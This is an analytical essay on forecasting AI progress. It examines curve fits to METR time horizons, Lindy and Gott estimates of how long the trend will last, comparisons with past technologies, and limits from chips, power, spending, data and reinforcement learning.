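Fitting the logarithm of the time horizon suits METR's measurements better than fitting raw minutes, because their uncertainty is proportional, often a factor of two in either direction. For a two-hour horizon, that is an hour or more, so a curve that stays within about 5 minutes of the points matches them much more closely than the measurements justify. Raw minutes may still be reasonable for someone who wants to know whether growth is slowing now, since they give more weight to the latest models.

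The logistic curve has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so on the same error measure the best logistic fit always does at least as well as the best exponential, even if the true trend is exponential. Ge and colleagues scored the curves in-sample, on the same points they used to fit them, and they list this as a key limitation. Only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection point (xAI's Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max), so the evidence for a bend rests on very few measurements.

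### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason why growth might look exponential until shortly before it levels off. They attribute much of the recent gain to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in written steps before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was the first that they count. Their formula for the time horizon h is

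h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve over time, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants fitted to the data, and reasoning is zero for models without that training. Because the two parts multiply, improvements in reasoning can keep the total rising after base ability has levelled off.

A general result has been proved for a simplified model in which progress is the product of several components, each following a logistic curve, with evenly spaced inflection points. With five components, progress first grows exponentially at five times the rate of a single component. The growth rate drops as each component levels off, and progress flattens after the last one does. Someone measuring partway through would see a fairly steady rise, even though fewer and fewer components were still growing.

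When fitted to METR's data, the model puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten. The reasoning date is more than six months after the last model in the data, so it depends on damping that had barely begun to show. Small changes in the assumed shape of the curve could move that date a long way.

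The fit provides weak support for the model. Its squared error is 203.69, compared with 2,874.67 for a version with exponentials in place of the two logistic curves, and Ge and colleagues read this as a sign that logistic growth is more plausible. But METR's plain exponential is a special case of the exponential version, with γ₂ set to zero, so fitting that version to minimise squared error would have given an error of 339.93 or less. The researchers instead fitted it to the successes and failures on individual tasks, so much of the difference in error may be unrelated to the shape of progress.

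Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and do not claim to have found the endpoint. They say they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of such growth are. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, the position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has a much firmer title but the same aim, and it calls for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts. The later horizons support them on one point, that a curve can fit the data closely and still forecast badly, as their own did.

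Ge and colleagues' central claim is that exponential growth will end unless new breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning keep arriving. This may be right, but it is hard to test, because anyone can credit continued growth to a new breakthrough after the fact. To make the claim testable, they would have to specify in advance what counts as a breakthrough. They leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another is coming.

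### Scoring curves on data they have not seen

An online reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, avoids the mismatch between error measures by fitting several shapes within one statistical model. It uses METR's newer data, up to GPT-5.2, and assumes that AI systems' ability changes over time in one of four ways. A straight line on this ability scale means that time horizons grow exponentially. All four shapes fit about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each shape reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. The author links the 125-year level to the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding.

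| Shape of ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levels off | almost never | almost never |

The reanalysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The reanalysis compared the four shapes by leaving out one result at a time and predicting it from the others. This guards against overfitting but doesn't test forecasting, because the remaining results include those of later models.

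Epoch AI designed its test to imitate forecasting. For METR's horizons, it first fits each candidate curve to models released up to January 2024 and predicts all the later ones. It then adds the next model to the fit, predicts the rest again, and repeats this until the end of the data. The main score is the typical error on models released within six months of each cut-off. Extra parameters give a curve no automatic advantage, because fitting past models closely doesn't improve the score if the curve predicts the next ones badly.

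A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best forecasts for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index that Epoch AI built from mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line, meaning no acceleration, did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not concentrated their training on such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a change.

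Epoch AI dropped observations one at a time to check whether a single unusual model could have determined which curve fit best. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the best one, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its size.

However, none of the eight candidates has a ceiling, so no result could have favoured an S-curve. The test could still have detected a slowdown, since the line for reasoning models might have turned out flatter than the earlier one. Including an S-curve would probably have made little difference, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling gives almost the same six-month forecasts as an exponential.

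Both groups therefore trace the recent gains to reasoning models but disagree about what follows. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as another logistic curve that will level off, while Epoch AI's best fit is a steeper line. By November 2026 the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, so reasoning had not levelled off on the schedule Ge and colleagues estimated. A logistic curve for reasoning with an inflection point a few years later would still fit the data.

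### "Every exponential becomes an S-curve"

People who distrust long extrapolations often argue that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve. Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* makes a version of this argument about four benchmark charts that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, had offered as evidence of exponential progress. On one of them, GDPval, which compares AI output with that of human experts, the fitted exponential doubles every 237 days. It had reached 87% in early March 2026 and would have passed the maximum score of 100% in April. A logistic curve is a better choice for such a chart, and the forecaster knows its ceiling in advance. But as with any saturated benchmark, that ceiling is a limit of the test and doesn't show where AI capabilities will level off.

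The slogan is still true of a measure with no maximum, such as the time horizon, because no real quantity grows forever. But it specifies neither the ceiling nor when growth will start to slow. Suppose the horizon is now one working week and is doubling every 3.6 months. If the ceiling is 10 working weeks, the inflection point is about 11 months away. If the ceiling is 1,000 working weeks, the inflection point is three years away. The slogan is true in both cases, but AI systems would be limited to tasks of a couple of months in the first and could do tasks that take people about 20 years in the second.

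Growth can also level off without following the second half of a logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues plot curves that are identical up to the inflection point and then diverge. Some approach the same ceiling at very different speeds, and others end at different ceilings. So a forecaster who correctly recognised the inflection point could still be wrong about the endpoint.

For short forecasts, an exponential may be the better choice even for someone certain that growth will end. The horizon is growing about tenfold a year, so if the ceiling is at least 100 times today's level, a one-year exponential forecast will be at most about 10% too high. That error is small compared with the uncertainty in a single METR estimate. For a two-year forecast to be as accurate, the ceiling must be at least 1,000 times today's level, and it must be ten times higher again for each further year.

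A chart that shows only an exponential can also mislead readers, who may assume that the rise will go on indefinitely and make investments or career decisions on that basis. Adding a bend doesn't solve this if the forecaster has no evidence for where it belongs, because a fitted curve tends to put it near the present. A more useful forecast gives several possible ceilings and the date at which growth would start to slow under each. The probabilities of those ceilings have to come from something other than the fitted curve.

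## Judging how long a trend will last from its age and from other technologies

Even when forecasters can't tell from the curve where progress will level off, they can estimate how much longer the trend is likely to last. One method uses only the trend's age. In a May 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander dated the current run of AI progress from 2019, making it seven years old, and estimated a 22% chance that it would end within two years. The other method is to look at what happened to technologies that once improved quickly.

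### From age to probability

Alexander's figure comes from the Lindy estimate, the rule that a process of unknown nature will probably last about as long again as it already has. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces the name to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who took it in 1982 from an anecdote about comedians' careers and Lindy's delicatessen.

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, reached the same rule by a different argument. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he estimated a 50% chance that it came during the middle half of the Wall's existence, which would mean the Wall would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The Wall came down 20 years later, and Gott (1993) published the argument in *Nature*.

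Let A be the age of the trend and T its total duration. If the moment of observation is random, the fraction A/T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within x more years if T is at most A + x, which means that A/T is at least A/(A + x). The chance of that is 1 − A/(A + x), so

P(trend ends within x years) = x / (A + x)

For a seven-year-old trend (A = 7), the probability of ending within two more years (x = 2) is 2/9, or 22%. The probability is 50% when x equals A, so the median remaining time is seven years. Gott usually gives a 95% interval, from A/39 to 39 × A, which here is about two months to 273 years.

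Alexander describes the result as seven more years "on average", but the mean is infinite because very long durations remain fairly likely. A seven-year-old trend, for example, has a 7% chance of lasting another 93 years. Ord describes another version of the rule, in which the mean remaining time equals the trend's age, A. The chance of lasting x more years is then (A/(A + x))², which gives the AI trend a 40% chance of ending within two years and a median of 2.9 more years. The two versions are incompatible, so anyone who uses the rule has to choose between them.

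A trend's age can help predict how long it will last, even if the trend doesn't become less likely to end as it gets older. Suppose a trend has a fixed chance of ending each year, either 50% or 5%, and a forecaster considers both equally likely at the start. The chance that it ends in its first year is then 27.5%. A trend with the 50% risk has less than a 1% chance of surviving seven years, while one with the 5% risk has a 70% chance. If the trend does survive that long, the forecaster should be almost sure that it has the 5% risk and put the chance that it ends in the following year at 5.5%, even though its actual yearly risk hasn't changed. Ord shows that if every yearly risk from zero up to some maximum is equally likely at the start, the forecast approaches the one from Gott's formula as the trend gets older.

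The risk can even increase with age. If it grows in proportion to the trend's age and only the scale is unknown, the squared formula applies, which gives the 40%. That formula may suit AI better if each further gain is harder to achieve than the last. If the risk grows exponentially, as it does for people in later life, the Lindy effect disappears. It also fades if the risk can't fall below some known minimum, which is 5% a year in the example.

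The rule can give rough probabilities for the ceilings that a fitted curve does not rule out. At its present pace, the time horizon would reach 1,000 working weeks in about three years. Under the rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 70% chance of lasting another three years. However, the present pace began after 2019, so seven years may be the wrong age to use.

### When the trend began

The choice of start date matters more than anything else in the calculation. The table applies Gott's formula in 2026 to four candidates.

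| Start | What began then | Age | Chance of ending within two years | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | AI as a field of research | 70 | 3% | 2096 |
| 2012 | rapid progress with neural networks | 14 | 12.5% | 2040 |
| 2019 | the scaling-up of language models | 7 | 22% | 2033 |
| 2024 | faster progress with reasoning models | 2 | 50% | 2028 |

The four probabilities don't contradict one another, because they refer to different trends. Progress could drop back to its earlier pace in 2028 while neural networks keep improving until 2040. A forecaster therefore has to decide which trend's end to predict, and then find out how long that trend has lasted.

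Alexander calls the 2019 date somewhat arbitrary, and his own reasoning favours a later one. He argues that the expected time until a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since its last change. On most of the measures Epoch AI tested, the last change came when reasoning models arrived in 2024, so the chance of another change within two years is 50%. The last change was a speed-up, and the next could be one too, so the 2024 date is suited to estimating how long the present pace will last. Counting from 2024, the chance that this pace lasts long enough to reach 1,000 working weeks is 40%, compared with 70% counting from 2019.

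An earlier start date makes more sense for forecasting the endpoint, because if capabilities stopped rising, the whole run of progress with neural networks would be over. Around 2012 is a reasonable start for that run. Training compute has grown at a steady exponential rate since 2010, and starting there gives 11% instead of 12.5%. METR's series starts in 2019 because GPT-2 is its first model, so the trend itself may have started earlier.

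The 1956 date is the hardest to defend because, although AI research is 70 years old, it has gone through periods of disappointment and lost funding, so rapid progress is much more recent. The 3% figure also implies a risk of only about 1.4% a year that progress stops. A war, a financial crash or a legal ban could each stop it, and many forecasters would put their combined risk higher than that.

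Forecasters can easily choose a start date for the trend that supports what they already believe, such as an early date if they expect AI progress to continue or the date of a recent breakthrough if they expect it to stop.

### Whether the moment is random

The physicist Carlton Caves attacked Gott's argument itself in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). He imagines a prisoner who knows that poison gas will fill the room after a timer has run for 30 minutes. The timer has run for 20. By Gott's rule, the prisoner has a two-thirds chance of living at least another 10 minutes, though the gas will certainly arrive in 10.

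The random-moment argument is sound for someone who knows that a process is under way but not when it began, because half of all such moments fall in the first half of a process. But Caves argues that once the forecaster knows the age of the process, the moment is no longer random. The forecaster should start with the odds they gave each duration beforehand, rule out durations shorter than the present age, and keep the relative odds of the rest. This leads to Gott's rule only if the starting odds of each duration T were proportional to 1/T², which assumes no typical duration. On this account, the forecast depends entirely on the starting odds.

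In 1999 Caves made the point by proposing a bet. He listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked out the six that were more than ten years old. For each, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. The rule gives each dog a 50% chance of living that long. Gott declined. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that all six dogs had died and that Caves would have won every bet.

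Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replies that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. He says the rule applies to a dog picked at random, and he expected his 95% interval to hold for at least 22 of the 24 dogs. He also cites larger tests, for which he had recorded 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his *Nature* paper appeared and 313 world leaders then in office. Ord reports that by 2016 all 42 shows that had closed had done so within their intervals, and about 94% of the leaders had left office within theirs.

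These tests are easier to pass than they appear because the top of the interval is 1,521 times the bottom. The middle estimate can be far off for a single case. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been running for 24 days and ran for another 765, while *Cats* had been running for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663.

Ord uses human lifespans to explain how both men can be right. If a forecaster estimated every year that each person's remaining years equalled their age, half the estimates would be too high and half too low. The method is well calibrated, but it gives a ten-year-old ten more years and a ninety-year-old ninety. Someone forecasting AI in 2026 is judging one trend of known age, as Caves did with each old dog, so good calibration over many trends is little help.

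Forecasters also don't ask their question at random times. Gott won't use his rule at a wedding, because guests come to see the beginning of the marriage. People ask how long AI progress will last because it has become striking, and this could distort the estimate in either direction. If most people ask soon after a trend becomes visible, they are like the wedding guests, and the trend will tend to outlast the rule's estimate. If interest instead doubles every year until the trend ends, three quarters of everyone who ever asks will do so in its last two years. By Gott's reasoning, a random person in that group would put the chance of an end within two years at 75% instead of 22%.

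### When knowledge should replace the rule

Gott accepts that other information can improve a forecast based on age alone. To show by how much, he calculated three 95% intervals for Bill Clinton's remaining time in office as of 27 May 1993, when Clinton had been US president for 127 days.

| Information used | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Days served so far | 3 days | 4,953 days |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 days | 4,295 days |
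| Earlier presidents and constitutional rules | 226 days | 2,796 days |

Clinton left after 2,795 days, which is within all three ranges. But Gott's formula also gives him a 9% chance of completing his first four-year term, and anyone who knew the length of a term would have rejected that estimate.

The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland defended the rule for cases where such knowledge is missing. In their example, as Gott describes it, an astronaut lands on a planet of geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. The astronaut knows nothing else about them but should still expect a geyser that has been erupting for ten years to continue longer than one that began ten minutes ago. Alexander makes the same point with geysers that last erupted 10 minutes and 100,000 years ago. Caves doesn't dispute this kind of case and calls the rule the "best bet" when a forecaster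 can't identify any time scale.

The disagreement about AI is therefore largely about how much anyone knows. Alexander thinks forecasters understand some parts of the process, such as how much data centres cost to build, but have little idea why larger models keep getting better or whether they will stop. He says the best forecast comes from understanding the process and treats the Lindy estimate as a fallback. He uses it mainly to argue that anyone who expects the trend to stop soon should explain how the process works or, failing that, why the Lindy estimate doesn't apply.

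This argument puts the same burden on people who expect AI progress to go on for a long time. By Alexander's figures, a seven-year-old trend has only a 41% chance of lasting another ten years. The rule is a reason to doubt anyone who is 90% sure, without saying why, that progress will end within two years or that it will last another ten. It can't settle much more, because chip makers' and power companies' construction plans already provide time scales for the next few years.

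### Air speed and solar power

A forecaster who looks beyond the trend's own age needs a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar to the present one. The choice of cases can determine the forecast. Alexander gives one example in which improvement stopped and another in which experts kept wrongly expecting it to stop.

The official air speed record rose from 1,822 km/h in 1956 to 3,332 km/h in 1965. At that rate of growth, it would have reached about 7,000 km/h in 1976. Lockheed's SR-71 instead set a record of 3,530 km/h that year, which still stands. Alexander counts three or four generations of engine in the history of the record. Each generation improved until it neared its limits, and then a better type replaced it. After the last one reached its limits, no government or company wanted a faster aircraft enough to pay for another.

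The Lindy estimate would have been no help in 1976. Official records began in 1906, so the trend was 70 years old, and the rule gave it a 1.4% chance of ending within a year. That chance falls as a trend ages, so it is always lowest just before the trend ends. Alexander suggests that an engineer and an economist would have done better, because the engineer could have worked out how fast that type of engine can go and the economist could have judged whether anyone would pay for another type.

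Official forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power. The researcher Auke Hoekstra compared the forecasts of new solar installations in the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* with what happened. Alexander summarises the result: the agency predicted every year that growth would level off, but installations kept growing at about the same rate. The United Nations made a similar error with falling birth rates, repeatedly forecasting that the decline would slow down. Fitted logistic curves also tend to put the bend near the present, but these forecasters made the error without relying on one.

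The price of solar modules halved about every five years, on average, from 1956 to 2013. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the 1956 price of a module able to generate one watt in full sunlight as $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price was $0.82, about 2,330 times lower. In 1980, when the trend was 24 years old, Gott's rule would have given it a 42% chance of lasting until 2013.

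### Extrapolation tested on 53 technologies

Two examples chosen to make a point can't show which outcome is more common. Farmer and Lafond tried to find out by testing a simple forecasting method on many technologies. They collected cost records for 66, from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk and polystyrene, and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant.

Their method extends a generalised Moore's law, which assumes that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. For each forecast, they averaged the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the latest five years and projected it forward from the latest value. They repeated this from every possible year in each record, using only the data up to that year, and made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

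They also derived how large the errors should be. Each year's cost changes by the average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. With m yearly changes to learn from, the expected squared error τ years ahead grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the average rate. With m = 5, the expression equals 1.2 for one year ahead, 10 for five years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is the square root of these values, so it is about three times as large at five years as at one, and nine times as large at twenty.

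The actual forecast errors grew almost exactly this way once Farmer and Lafond allowed an unusually good or bad year to carry over partly into the next. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make extrapolation useless. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this well. For solar modules, the method gave only about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be as high as in 2013.

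The sample probably makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at each whole record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A technology that improved for a decade and then got worse might have failed that check. The 13 they excluded include nuclear electricity, whose cost in the United States rose two- or threefold. AI forecasters can't apply the same filter because the full record doesn't exist yet.

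The test is still a useful guide to how uncertain an extrapolation should be. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, with yearly noise of about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both measured in natural logarithms. For METR's 2019–2025 trend, a doubling every 207 days, that formula gives noise of about 0.95 a year. With seven years of data, the central forecast is that the time horizon will grow 11.5-fold in two years. The range of one standard error either way runs from 2.5-fold to 53-fold, so even the low end is growth rather than a plateau. This is a rough guide at best, because the trend is faster than any in Farmer and Lafond's sample, and they studied costs rather than time horizons.

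*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 follow-up, compares Moore's law, under which costs fall at a steady rate over time, with Wright's law, under which they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law uses more information and should in principle forecast better, but the two methods' errors were highly correlated. When production grows exponentially, their forecasts are nearly the same. They differ when production growth slows, because only Wright's law then predicts slower progress. If AI follows something like Wright's law, with training compute in place of production, a forecast based on time alone will go wrong once developers can't keep expanding their training runs.

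### Which one AI resembles

The air speed record measures the best performance anyone has achieved, while Farmer and Lafond measure the cost of making a given product. Cost can keep improving after performance stops, as it did when flying became much cheaper for decades after airliners had stopped getting faster. AI has both kinds of trend, so evidence from solar panels and polystyrene better supports a forecast that today's capabilities will get cheaper than one that the best systems will keep getting more capable.

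Progress at the frontier of AI has some of the features that eventually stopped the air speed record from rising. Each generation of models has needed far more training compute than the last, so each has cost more to train. Developers have also relied on new methods, such as reasoning, much as aircraft designers relied on new engines. Progress could therefore end if current methods reach their limits and no replacement arrives, or if a replacement exists but nobody will pay for it.

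AI would be more like solar power if its gains kept creating their own demand. Cheaper solar modules attracted more buyers, and the larger market helped make modules cheaper still. This did not depend on buyers wanting record-breaking panels. The equivalent in AI would be customers paying enough for each improvement to fund the next, and falling costs opening up new uses for existing models. Aircraft makers lost that kind of support when more speed was no longer worth the price to passengers. A forecaster can look for the same change in AI by checking whether buyers still pay more for the most capable model when a cheaper one can do most of their work.

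## Looking for limits in chips, power, data, money and method

Continued AI progress depends on chips, electricity, training data, better methods and customers' willingness to pay. A forecaster can ask when growth in each of these must slow.

Limits differ in how much they rule out. A shortage of an input such as electricity slows every system that depends on it until someone finds more or learns to use less. A method can stop producing gains even when every input is plentiful, and further progress then requires a new method. Only a limit on what any possible system could do would be permanent.

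For an input, the calculation is short. Let x be the amount in use now, L the most that could be available, and g the factor by which use grows each year. If L also grows, by a factor m each year, use reaches the limit after n years, where

n = ln(L/x) / ln(g/m)

The date when use reaches the limit L depends on the logarithm of L, so even a large error in L changes the date fairly little. If use doubles every year and the limit stays fixed, a forecaster who sets L ten times too low predicts a date only 3.3 years too early.

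### Chips and electricity

Training compute, which has been more than quadrupling every year, is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the training run. Developers can't keep lengthening runs, because a model that took three years to train would be out of date on release. Emberson and Edelman (2025), cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), concluded that the largest runs will probably stop getting longer around 2027. If runs had been getting 25% longer each year, for example, stopping there would by itself cut the growth of training compute from fourfold to 3.2-fold a year.

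The rest of the growth has to come from more chips and faster ones. Revenue at Nvidia, the largest supplier, was 106% higher in the quarter to July 2026 than a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Revenue depends on prices too, so it is only a rough guide to the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* concludes that a shortage of computing power is probably coming soon if present trends continue, particularly for agents that keep a lot of text in memory. Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive to use and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

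How soon a chip shortage arrives depends heavily on which models people run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if every agent used a leading model, or billions if they used efficient open models. A shortage limits how many people can use the best systems, but it affects how capable those systems become only indirectly, by leaving developers fewer chips for training.

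Electricity is further from its global limit. AI data centres have a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York State needs at peak demand, according to the Stanford figures in Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026). The world's power stations produce roughly 3,500 gigawatts on average, so AI uses less than 1% of that even if every data centre runs at full load. If that demand doubled every year, it would reach a tenth of world generation in about three and a half years. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, so compute can grow faster than power use.

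Local opposition may slow data-centre construction before the world runs short of power. In November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). Companies can build elsewhere, but that takes time.

### How long spending can keep growing

Money pays for the chips and the power, and its limit is easier to estimate. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The table projects spending forward at that growth rate. It uses a round figure of $120 trillion for world output in 2026 and an assumed growth rate for output of 5% a year, before adjusting for inflation.

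| Year | Capital spending of the four companies | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.0% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 2.9% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 4.9% |
| 2031 | $12.6 trillion | 8.2% |

Spending would reach 5% of world output after about four years. Total world investment is roughly a quarter of output, so four companies would then account for a fifth of all investment. The 5% limit is arbitrary, but the date doesn't depend on it much. Spending would reach 2% after 2.3 years and 10% after 5.4. The growth rate matters more. If spending grew 40% a year, it would take more than seven years to reach 5%.

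So growth of 77% a year almost certainly has to end by the early 2030s, but spending need not fall then. If their spending reached 5% of world output, the four companies would be buying about ten times as much equipment each year as in 2026, even if chips got no cheaper. Capabilities could keep rising with that much equipment, though probably more slowly.

Individual AI developers have been growing faster than this and will have to slow down sooner. A developer can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, but only until it has most of them. Anthropic's spending on compute quadruples every year and OpenAI's triples, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Two more years of fourfold growth would bring that to almost $640 billion a year, nearly as much as the four technology companies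 together planned to invest in 2026.

Investors could also stop paying long before 5%. Constantin quotes a Stanford University panel of AI experts, which concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way" and found no effect yet in economy-wide statistics or companies' returns. Such figures are weak evidence about capability, but investors look at returns when deciding whether to fund the next data centre.

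### Text data and the walls that fell

Many forecasters expected training text to run out first. Developers build a language model mainly by pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. *Training compute-optimal large language models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) showed that a developer with more compute should increase the number of parameters and the amount of text in equal proportion. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so four times the compute calls for twice as much text. If compute quadruples every year, the need for text doubles every year, and even a stock of text ten times the amount in use would last just over three years.

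In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues compared this kind of demand with the amount of text that people have made public. They forecast that, between 2026 and 2032, the largest training sets would become as large as the entire stock. They thought that text written by models, data from other fields and more efficient learning might allow progress to continue.

Reinforcement learning turned out to be the most important replacement. It eases the shortage of text because the model generates its own training material by attempting problems. In October 2025, Ord wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pre-training had stalled. Yet on most of Epoch AI's measures, progress sped up after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. A forecaster who correctly predicted that pre-training would slow, and therefore expected capabilities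 to slow too, would have been wrong about capabilities.

In *AI Goes Mainstream*, the same Stanford panel gives a mixed account of scaling, which means building models with ever more compute and data. This is the November 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which appears every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists its twelve takeaways. According to the first, scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and towards more compute at the moment of use. In Constantin's account, the panel also expects smarter algorithms and smaller models.

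Her headline, that scaling is "running out of road", is bleaker than the takeaway, which describes a change of method. The last of the twelve takeaways is a warning that if the current pace continues, the next five years will surprise people as much as the last five did. The panel therefore expects limits on inputs but doesn't treat them as the end of rapid progress.

The study's record is a reason for caution about predicted limits. According to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, the 2021 panel thought AI was unlikely to develop common-sense reasoning, but models such as ChatGPT soon proved it wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the page for a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, asks why even insiders underestimated how far scaling would go.

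Past walls that fell don't prove that the next one will. Suppose a forecaster has seen s walls fall and none hold, and began by treating every possible chance of a wall falling as equally likely. The chance that the next n walls all fall is then

(s + 1) / (s + n + 1)

After three limits have been overcome, the chance of overcoming the next is 80%, but the chance of overcoming all of the next four is only 50%. These figures also assume that the limits are alike, and the record they rest on is biased. Anyone who looks back while progress is still under way will find only limits that were overcome, because one that held would have ended the progress. Aircraft designers, for example, replaced each type of engine that reached its limits until the last, which they did not replace.

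A new training method can also be less efficient than the one it replaces. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

### The gain from longer thinking

Ord argues that the method that got AI past the data wall is now close to its own limit. Reasoning models improved both because reinforcement learning made them better and because it taught them to make good use of much longer thinking, meaning the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. A developer pays for training once, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every use.

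To separate the two effects, he compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model he assumes it was developed from. He estimated how well the new model would do if it wrote no more than the old one, and credited that improvement to training. He credited the rest of the gain to writing up to 30 times as much. The table gives both parts in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain from training | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
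|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock mathematics contest (OTIS AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These figures come from one model family and rest on an assumption about which model came before it. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier suggested a roughly even split, but the model version they used to isolate the effect of training still wrote about twice as much as the older model.

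In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord examines what further training could add, using two charts OpenAI published when it announced o1. They show the model's results on a mathematics contest. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half the first, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds. At that rate, matching the first gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, because it needs twice as many tenfold increases.

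Developers could take such steps while reinforcement learning used a tiny part of the total compute. The table sets pre-training compute at 1 and increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold in each row. By Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase brings the same benefit as having the model do about three times as much thinking.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase on previous row |
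|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

xAI's Grok 4 had apparently reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought in October 2025 that other companies were close to it, and that one more tenfold step would be the end of cheap gains. He estimates that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every one of its 200,000 chips with five data centres the size of the one that trained it. Longer thinking would remain, but he describes it as giving a model more time, which is different from making it more intelligent.

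Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the gain comes with longer thinking but disputes how long the extra cost will last. The price of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, because chips improve, smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, and newer models reach the same answer with less text. On FrontierMath, for example, scoring about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. After allowing for a higher price per token, Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

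If costs fall fivefold to tenfold a year, a thirtyfold increase is offset in 18 to 25 months. Efficiency has limits too. Epoch AI expects that models below some size are too small to be capable agents, and it finds that models trained to imitate larger ones are less robust. These models also tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so costs may fall more slowly for real work.

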